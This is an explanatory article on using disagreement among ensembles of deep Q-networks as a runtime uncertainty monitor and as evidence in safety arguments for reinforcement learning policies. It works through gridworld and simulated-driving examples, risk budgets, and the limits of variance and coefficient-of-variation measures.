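# Ensemble uncertainty estimates as safety evidence for reinforcement learning policies

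## Why a learned policy needs a measure of its own uncertainty

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Robotics, autonomous driving and industrial control all use such policies, and a bad action in any of them can hurt someone. One proposed safeguard is to train an ensemble, a set of networks (its members) trained separately for the same task, and watch where the members disagree while the system runs. Disagreement is supposed to mean that the system is in a situation its training did not prepare it for. How far disagreement can support a safety claim depends largely on what else causes it.

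*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) studied the problem on a very small example. An agent had to cross a 10 by 10 grid to a goal square while avoiding obstacles, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. Each agent trained for a million steps on grids with ten randomly placed obstacles. The researchers then added one obstacle of a kind that never appeared in training. The agent still output a move in the same form as any other, with nothing to indicate that it was a guess.

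A learned policy returns an action in every situation, including those entirely unlike its training, as Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues pointed out in *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

### States, rewards and Q-values

A state describes the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the agent, the goal and the obstacles. The rewards follow *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), which used a similar gridworld. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives +100 and ends the episode. A Q-value estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies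 between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the goal lies two squares to the right of the agent and one square up, with nothing in the way. The shortest route takes three moves. If the agent goes right and then follows the best route, the Q-value is

$$-1 + 0.9 \cdot (-1) + 0.81 \cdot 100 = 79.1.$$

Going up first also leaves two moves to make, so its Q-value is 79.1. Going left or down wastes two moves, so the Q-value of each is about 62.2. Up and right therefore tie under a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value.

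Nobody gives the agent these numbers. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in the state and puts out one Q-value for each action, and it learns largely from its own estimates. After each step, training compares the old estimate with the reward that just arrived plus the discounted best estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = y_t - Q(s_t, a_t), \qquad \text{where } y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{copy}}(s_{t+1}, b)$$

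Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$, $y_t$ is the target, and $b$ runs over the moves available in the next state. $Q_{\text{copy}}$ comes from the target network, an older copy of the network that training refreshes only occasionally, so that the target does not change with every update. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error $\delta_t$.

Suppose the current estimate for "right" is 60, and the network correctly values the next square at 89. The target is $-1 + 0.9 \cdot 89 = 79.1$, the error is $+19.1$, and the estimate moves up towards the truth. If the network wrongly values the next square at 50, the target is 44, and the estimate moves down, away from the truth. These mistakes spread backwards along a route until real rewards correct them, and those corrections come only from places the agent visits. For an input unlike anything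 in training, the four Q-values are arbitrary, but the agent still picks the move with the largest one.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A situation is in-distribution if it is like those seen in training and out-of-distribution if it is not, but researchers differ on how similar it must be. Sedlmeier and colleagues counted only the exact pairs of state and action that occurred in training as in-distribution. Taken literally, that would flag almost everything, because ten obstacles fit on a hundred squares in about 17 trillion ways and a million training steps can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Eilers and colleagues expect an agent to cope with layouts slightly different from those in training, since the network is meant to generalise, and they worry about situations too dissimilar for that. Their reading seems more useful for a safety engineer, though it leaves the boundary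 to judgement.

It also matters what has changed. In a change of dynamics, the world responds differently to the same action in the same state:

$$P_{\text{train}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \neq P_{\text{test}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In a change of observations, the same state looks different to the system, where $o_t$ is what its sensors deliver:

$$P_{\text{train}}(o_t \mid s_t) \neq P_{\text{test}}(o_t \mid s_t)$$

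*RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing how well policies withstand disturbances, classifies altered friction, gravity and wind as changes to the dynamics, and sensor noise and bias as changes to the observations.

The distinction affects what any monitor can catch. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent can start on the left or the right. At first, 70% of runs start on the left, and the camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% start on the left, but someone has mirrored the camera, so it reports each start as the opposite side. The camera reports "left" in 70% of runs in both cases, so the starting observations alone can't reveal the change. A monitor can detect it only once the agent moves and the picture shifts the wrong way.

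Detectors can be much better at catching corrupted observations than changes in dynamics. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, trained a DQN to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of fault and tried eight detectors on each. They scored the detectors by how often a faulty moment ranks as more anomalous than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best detector scored at least 0.998 for noisy, missing and time-shuffled readings, but only 0.636 for a change in how the craft responded to one of its engines. A simple delay in the observations was also hard to detect, with a best score of 0.697. In the hard cases, each reading seems to look ordinary on its own. These figures come from one simulated task with twenty episodes per fault, so the exact values probably won't carry over to other systems.

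The strange obstacle in the grid is a fairly easy test by this standard, because it appears in the agent's input as something new. If the floor became slippery but the grid still looked familiar, a monitor that only compares the ensemble members' responses to the current observation would have no evidence of the change.

Wibowo and colleagues list five places where a change can enter: the starting state, the observations, the execution of the policy, the dynamics and the reward. They conclude that strong performance under one kind of change does not establish strong performance under the others. Haider and colleagues did a similar analysis for a driverless warehouse vehicle, tracing hazards such as a changed layout, noisy sensors and workers in its path to one or two components each. A claim about a monitor should be as precise about which changes it covers.

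### Two sources of uncertainty, and the idea of an ensemble

Uncertainty can come from a lack of training experience, which is called epistemic uncertainty, or from chance in the environment, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Sedlmeier and colleagues illustrate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the problem of predicting how far a car on a highway travels in a given time. If nobody records speed, the distances will scatter however many cars are in the data, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data include speed but every car drove at the same speed, the effect of driving faster is unknown but learnable, and the uncertainty is epistemic. The boundary between the two depends on what is measured, because adding a speed sensor makes some of the apparently random variation predictable from data.

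For unfamiliar obstacles, the uncertainty to measure is epistemic, and an ensemble is one way to measure it. The members start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. Training brings their estimates roughly together where the data determine the right answer, but the estimates stay apart where data are missing. The spread between them, which can be calculated with several formulas, therefore serves as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' gridworld, the gap between the spread on the training layout and the spread on the most altered layout grew as training went on. The effect can also appear inside the training distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), a study of simulated driving, uncertainty stayed high for events that occurred in training,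 but too rarely to shape the networks.

Disagreement among ensemble members is only a proxy for uncertainty, and Mittag and colleagues warn against reading it as a calibrated probability that something is wrong. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) presents experimental evidence that epistemic uncertainty can collapse in wider networks, which would leave the members agreeing where they have no grounds to.

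Well-trained ensemble members also choose different moves at a fork with two equally short routes to the goal. A monitor that compares only their moves cannot distinguish this harmless tie from a situation that training never covered.

The worked example above contains such a tie. One ensemble member might value "up" at 79.2 and "right" at 79.0, while another has the two values reversed. Both have learned the task, but they choose different moves. Eilers and colleagues found this pattern along the diagonals leading to the goal. The agent can't move diagonally, so from those squares it has two equally good first moves. They note that these squares are no more dangerous than any others, even though the members disagree there.

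### The monitor's place in the system

Ensemble disagreement improves safety only if the system acts on it. Usually, the policy proposes an action and a separate uncertainty monitor computes the uncertainty for the same situation. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the monitor raises an alarm and the system switches to a fallback policy, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as slowing down or stopping. Sedlmeier and colleagues also mention handing control to a human supervisor.

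Researchers have tried versions of this in simulated driving. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) barred any action whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. In the intersection study, the agent switched to a safe fallback action instead. Neither paper claims a formal guarantee. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle to need a further safety layer underneath, though the uncertainty monitor might reduce how often that layer has to act.

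*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers some evidence that monitoring helps, from a less dangerous field. It tested Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming, on 30 pairings of training data with unfamiliar test data. Three versions with a monitor all beat the unprotected controller on worst, average and median performance. But the version that relied on an ensemble of agents did worse than the other two, and its average was below that of a controller acting at random. The researchers blamed the high variability of training, which makes agents differ for reasons unrelated to the situation they face. This is a reason for concern about any monitor that works by comparing agents' actions.

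A monitor is justified by its role in a safety argument, a structured case that links the claim that a system is acceptably safe to evidence and stated assumptions. For the grid agent, Eilers and colleagues take this claim to be that the remaining risk of hitting an obstacle is sufficiently low. Training on more kinds of obstacle would support the claim by removing errors from the policy, while the monitor supports it by limiting the harm from errors that remain. Eilers and colleagues present the monitor as one measure among several and describe it as an external observer, outside the learned component. This describes the architecture accurately, but ensemble members trained in the same environment can all fail in the same situations.

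### Where the question of equally good actions came from

In *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation with overlapping alternative Predictions*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Eilers, Schmoeller da Roza and Roscher (2022) of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems argued that most available methods could not deal with states where several actions lead to similar results. They proposed a way of counting the ensemble members' choices that could. The 2023 paper, written for a workshop on AI safety, made the method part of a safety argument. In it, Eilers and colleagues credit Sedlmeier's group with having raised the problem earlier, but object that the group only computed an overall estimate for each training epoch rather than one for each state. Both Fraunhofer papers are workshop papers about small grids, so they are better evidence that the problem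 exists than that anyone has solved it for real machines.

The group also changed how it described alternative actions, in a way that matters for safety. In the conference's listing of the 2022 paper, *Ensemble based uncertainty estimation with overlapping alternative predictions*, the alternatives are "multiple feasible actions in a given state". In the abstract that Fraunhofer published, they must have "a similar performance outcome". By 2023, the group described them as equally valid and also as representing a safe state. A feasible action may be worse than another, and actions that are equally good by the reward may differ in safety. In the worked example, no reward or penalty depends on how close the agent passes to an obstacle, so the matching values of 79.1 for "up" and "right" reflect the length of the two routes and not their risk.

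## Turning a hazard into a requirement on the monitor

Engineers can't test a monitor against the requirement "the vehicle must not hit things", because it doesn't specify how many dangerous situations the monitor may miss, and no amount of testing can show that a vehicle will never hit anything. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call for measurable requirements, such as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, rather than "a robust detector". To set X and Y, a team has to decide how much harm the whole system may cause and then work out the monitor's share.

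### Six stages and a delivery vehicle

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building a safety argument while developing a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the original method, which covers supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation for reinforcement learning.

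Their example is a simulated wheeled vehicle that delivers goods. It has to reach its destination within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out. The route has one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speeds of the two wheels.

Stage 1 is safety scoping, in which the team studies the system and its surroundings and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. A structured hazard study found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones put the goods at substantial risk. A collision damages the vehicle and endangers the staff who have to retrieve it. The team arrived at three requirements:

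- SR1: the vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: the vehicle spends no longer than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone.
- SR3: the vehicle avoids hitting the obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1".

SR3 is meant to require that the probability of a collision be at most 0.1, judging by the formula that the verification team later checks. Read literally, its wording could mean that the vehicle needs to avoid the obstacle in only one mission out of ten. Readers have to correct the formulas too, because they use the paper's code for "collided" in place of its code for "reached the goal", and vice versa. As written, the formula for SR1 requires a collision in at least 60% of missions.

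In Stage 2, Imrie and colleagues translate these requirements into a form that engineers can build to. For an object detector, this might be a limit on wrong detections, since each output is either right or wrong. A single wheel command is harder to judge. Turning towards the obstacle is harmless if the next command turns away again, and nobody has a list of correct commands, because the agent has to find them. The team therefore applies the requirements to sequences of steps. All three requirements carry over unchanged because the policy fully controls this vehicle. A policy that only steered would need narrower ones. The team also tells the engineers that SR2 and SR3 can conflict with reaching the goal, since the shortest route may pass through an unsafe zone.

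Stage 3 normally produces datasets, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so three plans take the datasets' place. The training plan specifies the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what to record. The internal test plan sets out how the developers will check their own work. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

The criteria that AMLAS applies to data now apply to the simulator and the training plan. Simulated inputs must match those from the deployed sensors, and simulated movement must match real movement. The episodes must cover the operating environment, and exploration should revisit states where useful. For the delivery vehicle, the plan places all the objects at random in each episode. Anyone who later adds a monitor should keep this plan, since it is the best available record of what the policy has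 had a chance to learn.

In Stage 4, the developers choose a reward function, train the policy and test it on 1,000 missions. In Stage 5, the verification team runs 500 missions with random positions and another 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also uses 5,000 runs to build a Markov model, a simplified map of the vehicle's possible states with a probability for each move between them. Software can then check this model against the requirements.

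| | Requirement | Developers' test | Random positions | Starts near obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions reaching the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle misses SR1 and SR2 when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3 to revise the plans. The shortfall on SR1 could be due to chance, because a policy with a true success rate of 60% would score 57.6% or less in about a quarter of such 250-mission tests. SR2 sets a limit for each mission, but the tests report averages, and an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions exceeding 20.

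In Stage 6, the team tests the policy in the full system and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour, which must record whole sequences of states. If the team uses the log to trace crashes to particular actions, it may add "post-shielding", which replaces the policy's action with a predefined safe one. Post-shielding is the closest thing in the example to an uncertainty monitor. None of the tests involved an unfamiliar kind of object, so the collision rates in the table don't indicate how the vehicle would handle one.

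### Measuring, fixing and measuring again

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) provides a way to decide whether a system needs a monitor and how good that monitor must be. Burton traces a failure back through a chain of causes. Gaps in the training data, for example, leave the model with an insufficiency, such as poor generalisation. The insufficiency stays hidden until an input triggers it and the model makes an error. The error becomes a failure only if nothing later in the system compensates for it. In the gridworld, the missing obstacle type is the cause, the sight of the strange obstacle is the trigger, the bad move is the error and the collision is the failure.

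The engineer first measures how often the system fails and compares the result with an acceptance criterion, the level of failure that counts as tolerable. If the system fails too often, the engineer looks for the errors responsible and their causes, then adds two kinds of measures. Design-time measures, such as better training data, a different network or a narrower operating area, make errors rarer. Operation-time measures, such as a plausibility check, a second independent calculation or an uncertainty monitor, keep the remaining errors from causing harm. The engineer repeats this loop until the evidence is convincing. Burton expects that for many applications the evidence will never be convincing unless the developers also lower their expectations of the system, for instance by restricting where it operates.

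For each class of error, Burton requires the operation-time measures to detect at least a stated share of the errors, which he calls the diagnostic coverage. If the class is "moves that would hit an unfamiliar obstacle", the monitor must detect at least that share of those moves, so its rate of missed alarms can be at most one minus the required coverage.

Burton developed the model for supervised learning and expects, but does not show, that its principles will adapt to reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is probably deciding what to count. Suppose a monitor has three time steps to notice an obstacle and misses it 30% of the time at each step. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss it at all three steps 2.7% of the time. But consecutive steps show nearly the same scene, so a monitor that misses the obstacle once will often miss it again, and the true figure could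 be close to 30%. It seems safer to state the requirement per encounter with an obstacle than per step. An alarm that comes too late for the vehicle to stop should count as missed, since Eilers and colleagues require detection early enough to bring the system into a safe state.

Eilers and colleagues went through the loop twice in their gridworld, first adding a monitor and then refining it. The number of missed alarms fell each time, but the team left the remaining false alarms for a third iteration.

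### Which uncertainties a monitor can reduce

Eilers and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in safety work, which are broader than the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of machine learning:

- Specification uncertainty is doubt about whether the stated requirements are appropriate and complete for every situation one can reasonably anticipate.
- Technical uncertainty is unpredictability in how the technical components perform, for example when a policy meets something it has never seen.
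- Assurance uncertainty is a lack of confidence in the claims about the system's safety, because the evidence or the reasoning behind them is weak.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes assurance uncertainty more concretely as not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the actual rate in operation.

A monitor works against technical uncertainty. The policy stays as unpredictable as before, but its unpredictable actions do less damage.

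A monitor that looks for disagreement does little about a wrong specification. The delivery vehicle's reward function shows how easily a specification can be wrong. As printed, the formula subtracts a collision cost of −10, which would give the vehicle 10 points for hitting the obstacle. This is presumably a typo, since the tested vehicle mostly avoided collisions. But if someone trained an ensemble on the printed formula, its members could all learn to drive into the obstacle, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Eilers and colleagues also note that a bad reward function can produce what looks like epistemic uncertainty. The engineer might then collect more training data when the fault is in the reward.

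An obstacle that nobody thought of is a partial exception. It is a gap in the specification, but a monitor may still catch its effects at run time. Eilers and colleagues intend their monitor for this purpose.

A monitor can add to assurance uncertainty, since someone has to demonstrate its performance too. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitoring typically reports whether the system has violated a constraint, but gives no quantified confidence in the probability of failure. A month without alarms might mean that nothing dangerous happened or that the monitor missed something dangerous.

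### A worked risk budget

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, which developers then refine and allocate to the subsystems. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) likewise breaks system-level safety targets down into quantitative requirements on components. The same can be done for a monitor. All the inputs below are invented:

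- An unfamiliar obstacle appears in 1% of missions.
- Without a monitor, the policy would hit it in 40% of those missions.
- The system may have at most 1 accident in 10,000 missions.

In 10,000 missions, the vehicle meets an unfamiliar obstacle 100 times and, without the monitor, would hit it in 40 of those cases. At most one of those 40 collisions is acceptable. If the fallback policy always works, the monitor can miss at most 1 of the 40 dangerous cases, or 2.5%.

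Real fallbacks sometimes fail. Let $p$ be the share of missions with an unfamiliar obstacle, $h$ the share of those in which the policy would hit it, $m$ the monitor's miss rate in these dangerous cases, $f$ the fallback's failure rate after an alarm and $A$ the tolerable accident rate. An accident happens if the monitor misses the danger, or if it raises the alarm and the fallback fails:

$$p \cdot h \cdot [m + (1-m)f] \le A$$

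Solving for the miss rate gives

$$m \le \frac{A/(p\,h) - f}{1-f}.$$

If the fallback fails once in a hundred alarms, the limit is $(0.025 - 0.01)/0.99$, or about 1.5%. If the fallback fails more than 2.5% of the time, even a perfect monitor is not good enough.

This budget is generous to the monitor because it leaves no room for accidents with familiar obstacles. If those accidents use up half the allowance, the monitor may miss only about 0.25% of dangerous cases, a sixth of the previous figure. The limit shrinks by the same amount if unfamiliar obstacles are twice as common as assumed. Their frequency is probably the weakest input, since it is an estimate of how often unanticipated things will appear. Burton points out that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for a complex system, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

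The miss rate must also be measured over dangerous cases, not unfamiliar ones. Hodge and colleagues found that some researchers equate the two, although a system can handle many unfamiliar situations safely. In the example, a detector that catches 97.5% of unfamiliar obstacles misses 2.5 of them in 10,000 missions. If these are all among the 40 dangerous cases, then even with a perfect fallback the vehicle has 2.5 accidents, and the budget allows one.

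The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a monitor that raised the alarm at every step would never miss anything. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and lead operators to disregard alerts.

This limit is tight for the delivery vehicle. In the developers' test, successful missions ended with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, so they took about 89 steps. If a monitor had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, about 59% of missions of that length would have at least one false alarm. If every alarm stopped the vehicle permanently, the success rate would fall from 60.2% to roughly 25%. SR1 requires a 60% success rate, so false alarms could end only about one in 300 of the missions that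 would otherwise succeed.

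## Training an ensemble and measuring disagreement about value

A monitor needs a number that is low in familiar situations and high in unfamiliar ones. With an ensemble of deep Q-networks, the usual candidate is the spread of the members' Q-values for the action the system is about to take. That spread depends heavily on how engineers train the members, so anyone judging the monitor also has to look at the training procedure.

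### Training the members

The recipe comes from Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents that explore better, not agents that give warnings. Carl-Johan Hoel and his co-workers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo later applied the recipe to simulated driving and used the spread as a safety signal. Their version works like this:

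1. Choose the number of members, $K$. The driving studies used ten. Create $K$ networks with separate random initial weights, and pair each with a second random network whose weights never change.
2. Give each member its own replay buffer, a store of past experiences. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state.
3. At the start of each training episode, pick one member at random. For the whole episode, the agent takes the actions that this member values most.
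4. After each step, flip a coin for every member. On heads, the new experience goes into that member's buffer.
5. Let each member draw a small batch from its own buffer (32 experiences in the driving studies) and adjust its trainable weights to reduce its own error $\delta_t$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the policy stops improving, which took three to five million steps in the driving studies.
7. After training, take the action with the highest mean Q-value across all the members.

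Step 4 is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by fitting the same model to different samples of the same data. With a fair coin, each member receives about half of all experiences. Half the data on a common situation is nearly as good as all of it, so the members reach similar estimates. If a situation occurred only three times in training, about one member in eight never saw it and another one in eight saw it all three times, so the members' estimates are likely to differ.

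Step 3 makes the agent explore. If a member overestimates the value of an untried route, the agent takes that route when that member is in control, and the resulting experience corrects every member's estimates.

Experts disagree about whether to resample the data for each member, according to *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles of classifiers. Some recommend it, while others recommend training every member on the full dataset, which should make the members more alike. The learning rate, batch size and regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) also affect how much the members disagree, and engineers usually choose these settings without considering that effect. The same presumably holds for Q-networks. If so, a spread of 2 has no fixed meaning, and a team that retrains its ensemble with a different learning rate can't assume that the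 old alarm threshold still works.

### Why a fixed random function keeps members apart

Bootstrapping can only produce disagreement from variation in the data. Osband and colleagues give the example of an environment in which the agent has never received a reward. Every sample of the data then contains only zero rewards, so the members may all learn to predict zero everywhere and agree even about states that none of them has visited.

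The second network from step 1, called a randomised prior function, is meant to prevent this. The Q-value of member $k$ is the sum

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a),$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the fixed random one and $\beta$ sets how much the random one counts. Training works as before, except that the sum, rather than $f_k$ alone, has to match the target.

Suppose two members have $\beta = 1$, and moving right in a familiar state is worth 79.1. The first member's random network outputs +6 there and the second's outputs −9. Training pushes $f_1$ towards 73.1 and $f_2$ towards 88.1, which cancels the random outputs and brings both sums to 79.1.

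If an unfamiliar obstacle now appears in the grid, the random networks might output −4 and +11. $f_1$ and $f_2$ have never been trained to compensate for these numbers, so they might output 75 and 84, which gives Q-values of 71 and 95. The members could still agree by luck, or because the trainable networks apply corrections they learned in similar states. This is desirable if the new state really is similar, but dangerous if it only looks similar.

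Separate initial weights also make ensemble members differ, but training overwrites those weights. Osband and colleagues suggest that the extra network helps because the initial weights no longer have to be both the starting point for training and the source of diversity.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that a version of this procedure, with noise added to the training targets, gives exactly the spread that Bayesian statistics prescribes. The simplest case is a single unknown value. If the members' random starting guesses have variance $\lambda$, and training observes the value $n$ times with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance across members is

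$$\frac{1}{n/\sigma^2 + 1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$, this is 1 before any observations, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. Ideally, the disagreement a monitor measures would also shrink gradually as experience accumulates. Nobody has proved the same result for deep networks, and Osband and colleagues present the linear result as a sanity check.

Their experiments support the idea indirectly. In one, an agent falls through an $N$ by $N$ grid, one row per step, with a small penalty for each move and a reward only if it moves right every time. Exploring at random takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes. Among ensembles of 20 members, only those with prior functions learned the task on large grids, and their learning time grew roughly with $N^3$. The members' value estimates for unvisited squares must have kept differing for long enough to lead the agent there. Larger ensembles did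 better, but the gains levelled off fairly early.

Choosing $\beta$ is mostly trial and error. The three driving studies set it to 1, 50 and 300 after informal searches. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, also tried several values of $\beta$ and $K$. In familiar traffic the choice made little difference, with collision rates between 1.5% and 3.0% across settings from no prior function to a very strong one and from three members to thirty. When other cars drove faster than in training, the spread stayed too low to give reliable warning if $\beta$ was too small or the ensemble had too few members. If $\beta$ is too large, the trainable networks struggle to cancel the random ones even in familiar states. A team that tunes its ensemble only on familiar situations would therefore be unlikely to notice that its settings are unsuitable for a monitor.

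### Variance and the coefficient of variation

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the members' Q-values for one action in one state:

$$\operatorname{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(Q_k(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is their mean. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, by the mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)]}}{\bar{Q}(s,a)}.$$

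Here are five invented members valuing the move "right" in the grid, first in the familiar state from the earlier example and then beside a strange obstacle:

| | Familiar state | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 79.2 | 85 |
| Member 2 | 78.8 | 40 |
| Member 3 | 79.5 | 62 |
| Member 4 | 79.0 | 71 |
| Member 5 | 79.0 | 22 |
| Mean | 79.1 | 56 |
| Variance | 0.056 | 502.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 22.4 |
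| Coefficient of variation | 0.003 | 0.40 |

Both measures easily separate the two states, but the mean alone does not, because 56 is an ordinary value for a square farther from the goal.

The earlier tie between "up" and "right" does not distort either measure. The two members' values are 79.2 and 79.0, so the standard deviation for each move is only 0.1.

The coefficient of variation has a different weakness. It can trigger an alarm even when the members agree, because dividing by a mean near zero makes it large. Suppose reaching the goal is worth +1 and a collision −1, and five members give an action the values 0.03, −0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01. Their standard deviation is only 0.017, but their mean is 0.01, so the coefficient is about 1.7. With the same spread around a mean of 0.81, the coefficient would be 0.02.

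A negative mean causes the opposite error. Values of −0.9, −0.1, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.6 show serious disagreement, with a standard deviation of 0.39. Their mean is −0.4, which makes the coefficient about −1. Both 2020 driving papers use a rule that accepts an action if its coefficient is below a positive threshold. Read literally, that rule accepts this action and any other with a negative mean. Using the absolute value of the mean would fix the sign but not the problem with means near zero.

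The coefficient also changes if someone adds a constant to the reward. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 100 to every Q-value. The best policy and the disagreement stay the same, but the coefficient for the unfamiliar state in the table would drop from 0.40 to 0.14. The variance would not change. It does depend on the units of the reward, though, since doubling all rewards quadruples the variance and leaves the coefficient the same. Dividing the standard deviation by a fixed amount, such as the reward for reaching the goal, might be a reasonable compromise. Hoel and colleagues switched from the coefficient to the variance in 2021 without giving a reason.

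### Tests on highways and at intersections

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, the agent controlled a 16-metre truck on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway with 25 cars, whose target speeds ranged from 15 to 35 metres per second. The agent chose once per second whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or brake hard. After about four million training steps, the coefficient of variation of the chosen action settled at around 0.01 and varied little. Since the reward per step is at most 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, Q-values in this task can't exceed 100, so the typical standard deviation was at most about 1.

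The researchers then put the trained agent in situations that training had not included. With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2, twenty times its normal level. Two other cases were less extreme:

- **A stopped car.** The truck was driving at 25 metres per second towards a stationary car 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary DQN braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also gave its highest mean value to keeping its speed, so without a monitor it would have crashed too. Once the stopped car came within the 200-metre sensor range, the coefficient rose above the threshold of 0.02 and the truck braked in time.
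- **A speeding car.** A car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The ordinary DQN changed lanes in front of it and caused a crash. The ensemble's coefficient was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for braking gently in the same lane, so the truck stayed where it was until the car had passed.

The stopped car shows that averaging over ten members doesn't protect against a shared mistake. All ten had the same gap in their experience, and only their disagreement revealed the problem. With the speeding car, the dangerous and safe actions fell just on either side of the threshold, so a slightly different threshold could have led to a crash or to needless hard braking. These are individual demonstrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the monitor would miss a danger.

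Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg came closer to such an estimate in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*. Their agent had to cross an intersection with up to four other vehicles, most of which drove through without reacting to it. The agent received +1 for crossing, −1 for a collision and small penalties for jerky driving. In familiar traffic, the coefficient averaged about 0.04 and stayed below 0.15 in 99% of cases, so the researchers set the threshold at 0.2.

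The trained agent still crashed occasionally in traffic like that in its training. In one crash, it failed to brake early enough, and its uncertainty rose sharply during the mistake. The researchers attribute this to the agent rarely reaching such states in training, so the trainable networks never learn to cancel the output of the random networks paired with them. With the monitor on, the agent braked in time, and all the collisions in the test episodes disappeared. The monitor also prevented most collisions when the other vehicles drove at up to 20 metres per second, compared with 8 to 12 in training.

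The result in familiar traffic calls for caution for two reasons. First, the researchers used sets of 100 test episodes, and an agent with a true collision rate of 3% would get through 100 episodes without a crash about 5% of the time. Second, the coefficient can rise even if the members' disagreement stays constant. As a vehicle gets into trouble, the value of its best action falls from near +1 towards −1, and the coefficient rises as that value approaches zero. Part of the warning may therefore have reflected the danger of the situation rather than its rarity. Such a warning is still useful, but it isn't evidence that the ensemble detects rare events.

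The 2021 study is better evidence because it used the variance and 1,000 test episodes for each agent. Hoel and colleagues again found somewhat fewer collisions in familiar traffic with the monitor on. They suggest a similar reason, that some situations that cause collisions are rare in training, so uncertainty stays high there and the monitor can detect them.

### Separating chance from ignorance

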